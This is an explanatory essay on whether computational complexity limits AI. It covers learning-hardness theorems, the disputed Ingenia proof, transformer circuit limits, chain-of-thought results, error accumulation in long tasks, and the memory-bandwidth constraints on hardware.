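Engineers routinely train large networks to near-zero error on their training data, largely because the networks have more parameters than they need to fit it. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with random ones, and a standard network with about 1.6 million parameters still fitted them perfectly. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must have memorised them, and it did no better than chance on new images.

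Extra parameters therefore avoid the difficulty in Blum and Rivest's theorem, but they don't explain why networks trained on real labels do well on new images. Engineers also accept approximate solutions, since nobody needs the best possible weights and even those would not let a language model predict every token. But this doesn't avoid the difficulty in Kearns and Valiant's problem, where finding any approximation better than guessing is intractable.

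The remaining explanation is the structure of the data. Unlike ciphertexts, photographs and sentences have regularities that make learning feasible. The hardness theorems apply to learners that must cope with any function an adversary chooses. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* places such worst-case arguments in a 60-year series of claims about fundamental limits. From the 1990s to the mid-2010s, some statisticians objected that neural networks had a high VC dimension, which means roughly that they could fit a great many arbitrary labellings. Zhang's experiment confirmed that they could, but the same networks did well on new images when the labels were real.

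### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and her co-authors, who work in cognitive science, computer science and philosophy, imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia who tries to build human-like AI under ideal conditions. Ingenia has error-free data on what people do in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour b is a string of m bits. B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might display in situation s. Ingenia can draw as many pairs (s, b) as she likes from a distribution D. Her program may be at most K bits long, a limit that represents the available memory. The task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program within this limit whose success rate p, the probability that it responds to a situation drawn from D with a behaviour in B_s, satisfies

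$$p \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) only has to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/n^d for some constant d once n is large. For example, if one of two possible behaviours is right, and n = 1,000 and d = 2, a program passes if it is right 50.0001% of the time. The method can also fail on some attempts, because its chance of finding such a program, δ(n), only has to be non-negligible too.

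van Rooij and colleagues prove that no tractable method can meet even this standard. They start from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one, along with a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. an efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly; or
2. no program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y with probability above ½ + 2^(−n^(1−δ)), where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1.

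The problem is to decide which. It looks easy, since the cases could hardly be further apart, but Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard.

Suppose Ingenia had a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. She could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance with K = k, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour. She would repeat this many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. If the best program beat chance by a non-negligible margin, she would answer case 1, and otherwise case 2. This takes polynomial time, so she would have a fast method for an NP-hard problem. Under the usual assumptions no such method exists, so she cannot have a tractable method for AI-by-Learning either.

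The difficulty depends heavily on the size limit. In case 1 of Hirahara's construction, the perfect program computes a parity. He points out that Gaussian elimination easily finds *a* rule that fits the data, and that the NP-hard part is deciding whether a shorter program would also fit. Writing out a parity on n bits takes about n bits plus a fixed amount of code, so an engineer with slightly more memory than that could solve these instances easily. Van Rooij and colleagues describe buying more memory as starting again with a larger K, but on the same data a larger K makes the task easier. They could remove this weakness by basing the theorem on cryptography, as Kearns and Valiant did, which requires a stronger assumption.

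Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the AI systems that already seem to behave like people cannot be solutions to an intractable problem, because engineers must have produced them with a tractable procedure or by cutting a longer one short. They call these systems "decoys", which they say look human in casual tests and fail in rigorous ones, and they cite studies in which apparent likenesses disappeared under closer testing. They also reject modelling the mind one piece at a time, because if engineers could tractably build the pieces and put them together, they would have a tractable route to the whole, which the theorem excludes.

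Models do make errors that people would not, but the theorem's standard is so low that this defence requires van Rooij and colleagues to maintain that current systems fail to beat chance by a non-negligible margin. Continuing human text is a human behaviour, and Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the token that a person actually wrote. If 100 of 50,000 tokens were acceptable at each point, a random choice would be acceptable 0.2% of the time. This comparison is relevant even if text is only a small part of human behaviour, because van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem to language as a capacity in its own right.

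### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error in van Rooij and colleagues' proof to a change in the meaning of D. They introduce D as the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. The reduction works only with this broader meaning. A method that learns human behaviour need not learn anything from Hirahara's specially constructed strings, so it need not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction does not arise. In the dinner example, the same mistake would be to conclude that seating a dinner with two-person committees is hard because seating problems are hard in general.

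The proof doesn't depend on the data being about humans, so the same steps would show that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, though a convolutional network learned to do it in 2012. They would also show that a computer cannot learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Guerzhoy includes this simpler case to answer anyone who might say that ImageNet is intractable and the engineers were lucky.

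The proof does establish that some efficiently computable functions are impossible to learn efficiently, which theorists have known since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues said their idealised conditions give a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy notes that they made Ingenia's job easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard to meet, but never showed that they hadn't also made it harder by requiring her method to work for every distribution.

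To repair the proof, someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and then reduce a hard problem to learning *that* distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their distribution D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak. It admits distributions full of strings that no person would produce.

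Some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as a cipher, because people can follow algorithms, including the scrambling functions of cryptography. But people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper for this. If the training data include what they write down, learning may become much easier. If the data leave it out, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting messages that someone has encrypted with a secret key. The training data may also contain the algorithm itself as computer code. And a few hard situations would not be enough to rescue the theorem as stated, because AI-by-Learning averages over all situations, so a learner that did well on 99% of them would pass easily.

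A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some functions over others. No learner is better than any other when averaged over all possible functions, but convolutional networks have a bias that suits natural images. Some bias may also suit human behaviour, and a proof would have to rule that out. Guerzhoy accepts that this is a challenge for future proofs rather than a flaw in the existing one, and doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

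The reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original. A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, so if producing them is computationally intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument is less convincing than the earlier reply because it omits a third possibility, that the general problem is intractable but evolution did not face one of its hard instances.

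Van Rooij and Guest do not seem to have published an answer to the objection about the distribution. In 2026 they restated their conclusion and also argued that a model that predicts behaviour may explain nothing about it. Radboud University's summary compares this to tide tables, since people could predict the tides long before they understood them. The argument may well be right, but it concerns explanation and does not show a limit on what a model can do.

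### Hardness at the sizes that matter

Even a flawless proof about human behaviour would show only how the work grows as n increases without limit, not how large n must be before the work becomes impractical. For example, a method that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps is exponential, but at n = 100,000 it needs about 22,000 steps, while a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10⁵⁰. The exponential method becomes slower only once n passes about 1.4 million.

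*Complexity no Bar to AI* describes the usual argument from complexity theory for a ceiling on AI. In this argument, intelligent agents mostly face NP-hard problems, which can be solved only at small sizes. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so it earns only slightly greater rewards and has little more effect on the world. The essay disputes nearly every step. One objection is that the worst case is often rare in practice. Researchers have found exact shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities, and one planning program solved a problem that translated into a logical formula with 1.46 million variables and 141 million clauses. Trying every combination would have been hopeless, but the solver could exploit the formula's structure.

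Small advantages can also matter a great deal. In 2016 the best chess program was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. Under the standard formula, the program would be expected to score 94% in a single game against him and to win about 99.8% of five-game matches. It reached this level without solving chess, which is computationally hard in its general form.

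None of this makes the hard instances easier. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue that complexity theory shows that discovering proofs is inherently difficult, and that AI successes don't count against this. AI systems have since proved major theorems, which is compatible with their argument because a system can prove many important theorems without an efficient method for proving every theorem. For the same reason, inherent difficulty doesn't determine which theorems a machine will fail to prove.

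P versus NP was still open in December 2026, according to a Quanta Magazine article that month on a related conjecture. After a run of AI results in complexity theory, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Lance Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he sees no good approach to proving it and still doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine.

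A proof of P ≠ NP would turn Blum and Rivest's theorem into an unconditional limit on training three-node networks. Kearns and Valiant's theorem would still depend on ciphers being secure, and the objection to the Ingenia theorem would still apply. Such a proof would not put machines at a disadvantage to people. Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, observes that the limit would plausibly apply to brains as well as computers, and that machines would only need better heuristics than ours to surpass us, not perfect ones.

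## What a fixed amount of computation per token can solve

If P ≠ NP, that limits all computers equally. Transformers, the networks behind almost all large language models, have an additional restriction because the work they do for each token depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, but not on how hard the question is. A model that has to answer in a single token therefore cannot do any task that needs more work than this. Most models can do more work by writing out intermediate steps first, though some researchers conclude that language models must fail at all such tasks.

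### One pass through a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the lists in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Parallel hardware suits the work within a layer, which handles all the tokens of a text at once, but the layers must run in order. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it performs 126 rounds of attention before it outputs a token.

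Computer scientists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are logic gates connected without loops. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input size. The gates can have any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰.

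The proof assumes that for an input of n tokens, the numbers inside the network have about log n bits, enough to store a token's position. Each arithmetic operation then becomes a small circuit of fixed depth, with majority gates to compute the averages in attention. A fixed number of layers therefore also has a fixed depth. Wider layers add gates but no depth, so a network with a thousand times as many parameters would still be in TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical system uses.

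TC⁰ includes multiplication, sorting and parity, although gradient descent fails to learn parity for other reasons. TC⁰ probably excludes many problems in which each step depends on the one before. For example, finding the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals a class called NC¹, which most theorists doubt. Similar conjectures imply that one pass cannot solve every system of linear equations, or always determine whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets.

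Nobody has proved these conjectures. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. The theorem also covers only exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs. A network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand rearrangements and 20 for a million, so a model with 126 layers might have enough layers to handle any list that fits in its prompt, if training could find this method.

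Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Since training at large scale depends on parallelism, these limits could be an inherent weakness of scaling.

### Writing out the steps

The cup problem becomes easy if the model writes down the order after each rearrangement. The model computes each new token in a separate pass that can use all the earlier tokens, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the output. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought, and developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to produce long ones.

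How much this helps depends on the number of intermediate tokens, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The table combines their results with a slightly tighter bound from Kolaitis and Sengupta for the second row.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
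| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | The cup problem and anything else that needs only a fixed amount of memory, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof of the result in the last row has a transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and each token records the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote. So t tokens are enough to simulate t steps.

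*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T tokens are enough to solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In its experiments, intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on problems like the one with the cups, especially for networks with few layers.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also use a slightly idealised transformer, and they point out that running a large model a polynomial number of times is likely to be impractical. Still, the theorems imply that a transformer can solve kinds of problems that seemed beyond it if it runs for more steps, each of which takes additional computation.

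### Combining two facts

A single layer can also pass on only a limited amount of information. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers a prompt that lists everyone's mother and then everyone's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. A single layer looks up both facts at the same time, so it has to summarise the list of professions without the result of the first lookup. The summary therefore has to work for every possible mother.

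A list that gives each of n people one of n possible professions can contain n log₂ n bits of information. A layer with H attention heads, each of which outputs d numbers of p bits, can pass on only H(d + 1)p bits. If that is less than n log₂ n, the layer must sometimes answer incorrectly.

GPT-3 had 96 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits per number, a layer could pass on 198,144 bits, so the theorem would apply only to prompts describing at least about 14,400 people. GPT-3's prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens, too few to describe that many. GPT-3 also had 96 layers, and the proof fails for models with more than one layer, because the first layer can look up the mother and the second can look up her profession. Real models combine facts internally, as in the Dallas example.

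Peng and colleagues also prove that a single layer needs at least on the order of √(n/Hdp) intermediate tokens to follow a long chain of such look-ups. For GPT-3's dimensions and a million people, this is about two tokens, ignoring constants. Their results for networks with many layers depend on conjectures like those behind the TC⁰ results.

They also give examples of real mistakes. In January 2024, GPT-4 was told that Jan was born a year after Nancy, who was seven years older than John. It gave the age difference between Jan and John as eight years instead of six. The theorems do not explain this mistake, because the prompt contained only two facts and GPT-4 could reason step by step.

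### The claim that harder tasks must fail

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, draw a much broader conclusion. Their argument has four premises:

1. Given a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a language model performs about N²·d operations.
2. No method can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires.
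3. Some tasks require more than N²·d steps. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which states that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time.
4. An agent that runs on a language model has the same limit, including when it checks another agent's work.

They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also count an accidentally correct answer as a hallucination.

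To support the first premise, they measured Llama-3.2-3B and found that it used exactly 109,243,372,873 FLOP on any 17-token prompt, whether the subject was renewable energy or algebra. Nearly all of this is the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token, since the N²·d part is tiny for short prompts. But the measurement covers only one pass, which produces one token. A thousand-token response takes a thousand passes, so the length of the prompt does not fix the total computation.

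This undermines Sikka and Sikka's first example, listing every string of k tokens from a vocabulary of n. There are n^k strings, and a model makes at least one pass for each string it lists, so its work grows as fast as the task. For n = 2 and k = 20, the list has about a million strings and 21 million tokens. That is too long for current models, but any computer would also have to print every string. Sikka and Sikka say that finding how many such strings exist is equally hard, but the answer is n^k, which takes only a few multiplications to compute.

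Their second example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the school method. The matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt that contains them has at least 2n² tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, N² is at least 400 million and the task takes a million multiplications, so the model has more than enough operations even in a single pass. In general, n³ exceeds N² only if n is greater than N^(2/3). With a million-token prompt, n would have to exceed 10,000, but two matrices of that size have 200 million entries, too many to fit in the prompt.

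Checking that a travelling salesman's route is the shortest possible is a better example of a hard task, but it is hard for every known kind of computer. Sikka and Sikka calculate that checking a 20-city route without shortcuts means comparing about 10¹⁷ alternatives. A standard method from 1962 needs only about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 400 million for 20, and researchers have solved much larger cases exactly.

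The time hierarchy theorem still implies that some yes-or-no questions are too hard for any single pass. Unlike the TC⁰ results, this does not depend on an unproven conjecture. But the result shows only that such questions exist, and it applies only to a model that answers immediately.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, first because each pass still does the same limited amount of work. This is true, but a computer's processor also does only a little work in each cycle, and it can complete a long computation over many cycles. Their second reason is that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. This objection is sound, because if every step takes at least one token, a model with a budget of a million tokens cannot write out a billion steps. But the budget is an engineering and cost constraint, and developers can raise it or find ways to use fewer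 tokens.

### Apple's puzzle experiment

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment at Apple as evidence that reasoning models fail on harder problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested language models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

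Shojaee and colleagues compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. Claude and DeepSeek's models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and soon fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached this size, the models used fewer reasoning tokens, although most of their budget remained. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

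Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blames the collapse on the design of the experiment. At 10 tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens. But a solution for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the output limit does not explain the collapse there. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, as one did "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer in a revised version of their paper that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the end. The revision leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

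Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, where pairs of people have to cross in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, yet the models were marked as failing these cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases, but most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. They suspect that larger versions of this puzzle are rare in the training data.

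Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. This suggests that the models knew the algorithm but could not reliably carry it out themselves. It would also explain why giving them the algorithm didn't help.

### How errors accumulate

Even a very low error rate is a problem in a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes T steps without error with probability p^T. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is

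$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If a model makes each move correctly with 99.9% probability, and errors are independent, its chance of solving a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi in 32,767 moves without a mistake is about 6 in 10¹⁵. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this kind of calculation in 2023 to argue that models that generate one token after another are "doomed".

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the same formula gives a reason for optimism. A model has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps successfully, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement that hardly shows on a test of single steps can therefore make a model capable of tasks ten times as long.

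Real error rates are not constant, however. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 steps. Models made more errors after the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, and larger models were no less susceptible. The wrong totals did not have this effect on Qwen's reasoning models.

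When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one error per 10,000 steps.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested whether such errors also explain the Tower of Hanoi results. It gave models an explicit algorithm, relabelled the disks at random so that the models could not recite a memorised solution, and asked for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle. Accuracy fell as expected if small random errors accumulate. But this is not the whole explanation, because in the Apple experiment Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which a constant error rate per move would not predict. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested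 models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, still describes a sharp collapse when a solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of.

### A million steps without an error

Engineers can correct errors before they accumulate. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Without correction, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of success.

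Their system made a separate call to the model for each move, with only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks in the prompt. *LEAD* (2026), which also tests this approach, notes that it prevents earlier mistakes in the context from causing new ones. The system asked for each move several times, discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and the required lead is k, the vote is right with probability

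$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The actual run had no errors.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long takes little more than ten times as much computation. But the system has to vote often. By the paper's formula, voting on blocks of 10,000 moves would take more than 10,000 times as much computation as voting on each move, because hardly any two blocks would match. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained only marginally from a majority vote on complete answers.

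Voting also works only if the model does not keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times, but one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. More importantly, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Their result shows that an unreliable model can carry out a very long plan, but not that it can devise one. They ask whether some important problems cannot be divided into easy steps, or whether finding the division is infeasible.

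### Calling a program

Running a program takes much less computation than having a model write out every step of a long calculation. Once a model has written a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi, an ordinary processor can produce all 32,767 moves for 15 disks in a fraction of a second, with practically no risk of error. The model only has to get a few lines right, and after that its token budget and error rate per move don't matter.

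Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test reasoning. That makes sense for studying what a network can do alone. But AI systems routinely write and run programs, so a cap on the network alone does not cap what these systems can do.

Some steps are difficult to program, such as judging which flight a traveller would prefer, and the model must do these itself. Programs also cannot make an intractable problem tractable. However, they can check a model's work as well as do some of it. A proof checker, for example, verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, so a model that makes a mistake can try again before the error affects the result.

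## Memory bandwidth and the cost of moving data

Reasoning models work around the limit on computation per token by writing more tokens, but to generate each one, a processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. For a single user, this takes hundreds of times longer than the arithmetic. Engineers call this imbalance the memory wall, and Constantin's forecast of slow growth in training computation rested on it. Whether it caps scaling depends mainly on how many times a processor can reuse each number it fetches.

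### The roofline model

If a chip can do at most P operations per second, and its memory delivers at most W bytes per second, a program with an arithmetic intensity of I operations per byte fetched can run no faster than

$$\text{speed} = \min(P,\; W \times I)$$

This is the roofline model, named after the shape of its graph, which slopes upwards and then goes flat at I = P/W. A program with a lower intensity is bandwidth-bound, because the processor waits for data, and one with a higher intensity is compute-bound (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

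To generate a token for one user, a dense model with 70 billion one-byte (8-bit) parameters has to read 70 GB and do 140 billion operations. The table compares Nvidia's H100, from 2022, with its Rubin chip, using Nvidia's published specifications for Rubin as of October 2026.

| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic (FLOP per second) | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 19.2 |
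| Time to read the parameters | 21 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Time for one token's arithmetic | 0.07 ms | 0.008 ms |
| Requests that must share each read to balance the two | 295 | 456 |

With a single user, the H100 spends about 0.3% of its time on arithmetic. If 295 users each need a token at the same moment, it can read each parameter from memory once and use it for all of them, and the arithmetic then takes as long as the reading. Rubin is much faster at both, but it needs even more simultaneous users for the two times to match.

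Moving data also takes energy. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from ordinary off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few for an operation on the chip. Those figures are for an old manufacturing process, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses less energy. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) puts a current HBM stack at about 40 watts for 1,638 GB per second, or roughly 24 picojoules per byte. At that rate, reading the 70 GB takes 1.7 joules, and sharing the read among many users divides that energy among them too.

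### How much data matrix multiplication has to move

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which can use each number many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers. The matrices rarely fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so software computes the answer in b × b blocks, called tiles. It keeps one tile on the chip, fetches b numbers from a column of the first matrix and b from a row of the second, multiplies each number from the column by each number from the row, and adds the products to the tile. That is 2b² operations for 2b numbers, or b operations per number fetched.

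In 1981 Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung proved that no other order of the same operations can do much better. They treated the calculation as a game, which *Spectral Lower Bounds on the I/O Complexity of Computation Graphs* (2019) describes. Each number is a point in a graph. A red pebble on the point means the number is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means it is in slow memory. The player has unlimited blue pebbles but only S red ones, and can compute a number only when all its inputs have red pebbles. The goal is to make as few transfers between the two memories as possible. Hong and Kung showed that multiplying two n × n matrices requires at least on the order of n³/√S transfers.

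A later geometric proof represents the n³ multiplications as the cells of a cube. Each cell's shadows on three faces mark the two numbers it multiplies and the entry of the answer it contributes to. The proof divides the calculation into stretches of S transfers each. During one stretch, the processor can work with at most 2S numbers from each matrix, the S it already had and the S it fetched, so no shadow covers more than 2S squares. Loomis and Whitney proved that a solid cannot contain more cells than the square root of the product of its three shadows' areas, so each stretch can include at most (2S)^(3/2) multiplications. Dividing n³ by this gives the minimum number of stretches, and multiplying by S gives a minimum number of transfers of order n³/√S.

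*Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) cites a sharper version, which for square matrices is

$$\text{transfers} \ge \frac{2n^3}{\sqrt{S}} - 2S$$

For large matrices, a processor can therefore do at most about √S operations per number transferred. Tiling gets close to this limit when its block nearly fills the fast memory.

The bound doesn't depend on the matrix size n, so although a bigger network has bigger matrices, the processor doesn't have to move more data per operation to multiply them. The bound is also easy to meet at present. Rubin needs about 911 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. A block of 911 × 911 one-byte numbers would provide that and take up less than a megabyte, and Nvidia's H200, two generations older, already had a 50-megabyte cache. But if arithmetic keeps outgrowing bandwidth, the square root in the bound means that each doubling of the ratio between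 them will require four times as much fast memory.

### Training, reading a prompt and decoding

Tiling helps only when both matrices being multiplied are large. In training, the text already exists, so the processor can multiply each matrix of parameters by a matrix that represents thousands of tokens. The same is true when a finished model reads a prompt. With a 4,096-token prompt, each one-byte parameter takes part in 8,192 operations per read, far more than Rubin needs.

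During decoding, the phase in which a model writes its answer, the model needs each token before it can compute the next. The processor therefore multiplies each matrix by a single list of numbers, so each parameter is used in only two operations every time it is read. Better tiling cannot help, because the processor must still read every parameter from memory at least once for each token.

In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared two networks of nearly the same size on an Intel processor: GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, and BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once. The two performed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took significantly longer at every text length they tried because it fetched far more data.

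Training still has to store intermediate results and exchange data between chips, which can itself become a bottleneck. Reinforcement learning also involves decoding, since the model has to write answers before the training program can reward them. That part of training is more like serving users, though a developer can generate many answers at once and doesn't have to return each one quickly.

### Arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth

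William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995, when they pointed out that processor speed and memory speed were both growing exponentially but at different rates, so the gap between them was growing exponentially too. Gholami and colleagues studied the next two decades of server hardware and found that peak arithmetic speed had tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth had grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that is growth of about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. Constantin's essay gives 30-fold as the growth in memory bandwidth, but in these data that is the figure for links between chips. The gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth is therefore smaller than the essay assumed, though still about 600-fold.

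Ma and Patterson found a narrower gap for Nvidia's processors. From 2012 to 2022, the processors' 64-bit arithmetic speed rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing.

Since then, whether arithmetic has outpaced bandwidth has depended on the precision of the arithmetic. Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic about nine times as fast as the H100, in line with Gholami's rate over four years. But its bandwidth is 5.7 times as high, while the older trend would have given 2.6. At 16 bits, Rubin's arithmetic is just four times as fast, so bandwidth has been catching up by that measure. Part of the improvement in bandwidth came from attaching eight stacks of memory to each processor instead of five, and part from faster stacks. A stack of HBM delivered 128 GB per second in 2013 and can deliver 2,048 in the 2026 generation.

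This bandwidth is expensive, and Ma and Patterson calculate that the price of HBM rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte of capacity and per gigabyte per second of bandwidth. It probably rose because stacks with more layers are harder to manufacture and package. Over roughly the same period, the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by about half. The capacity of the individual chips in a stack is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten.

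### The memory shortage of 2026

Patel and Singh, citing the International Energy Agency, report a shortage of HBM that began in 2025 and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. HBM and ordinary memory both consist of DRAM chips, and in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) links the AI industry's demand for HBM to shortages across other industries. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint estimates that worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. These figures imply that the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

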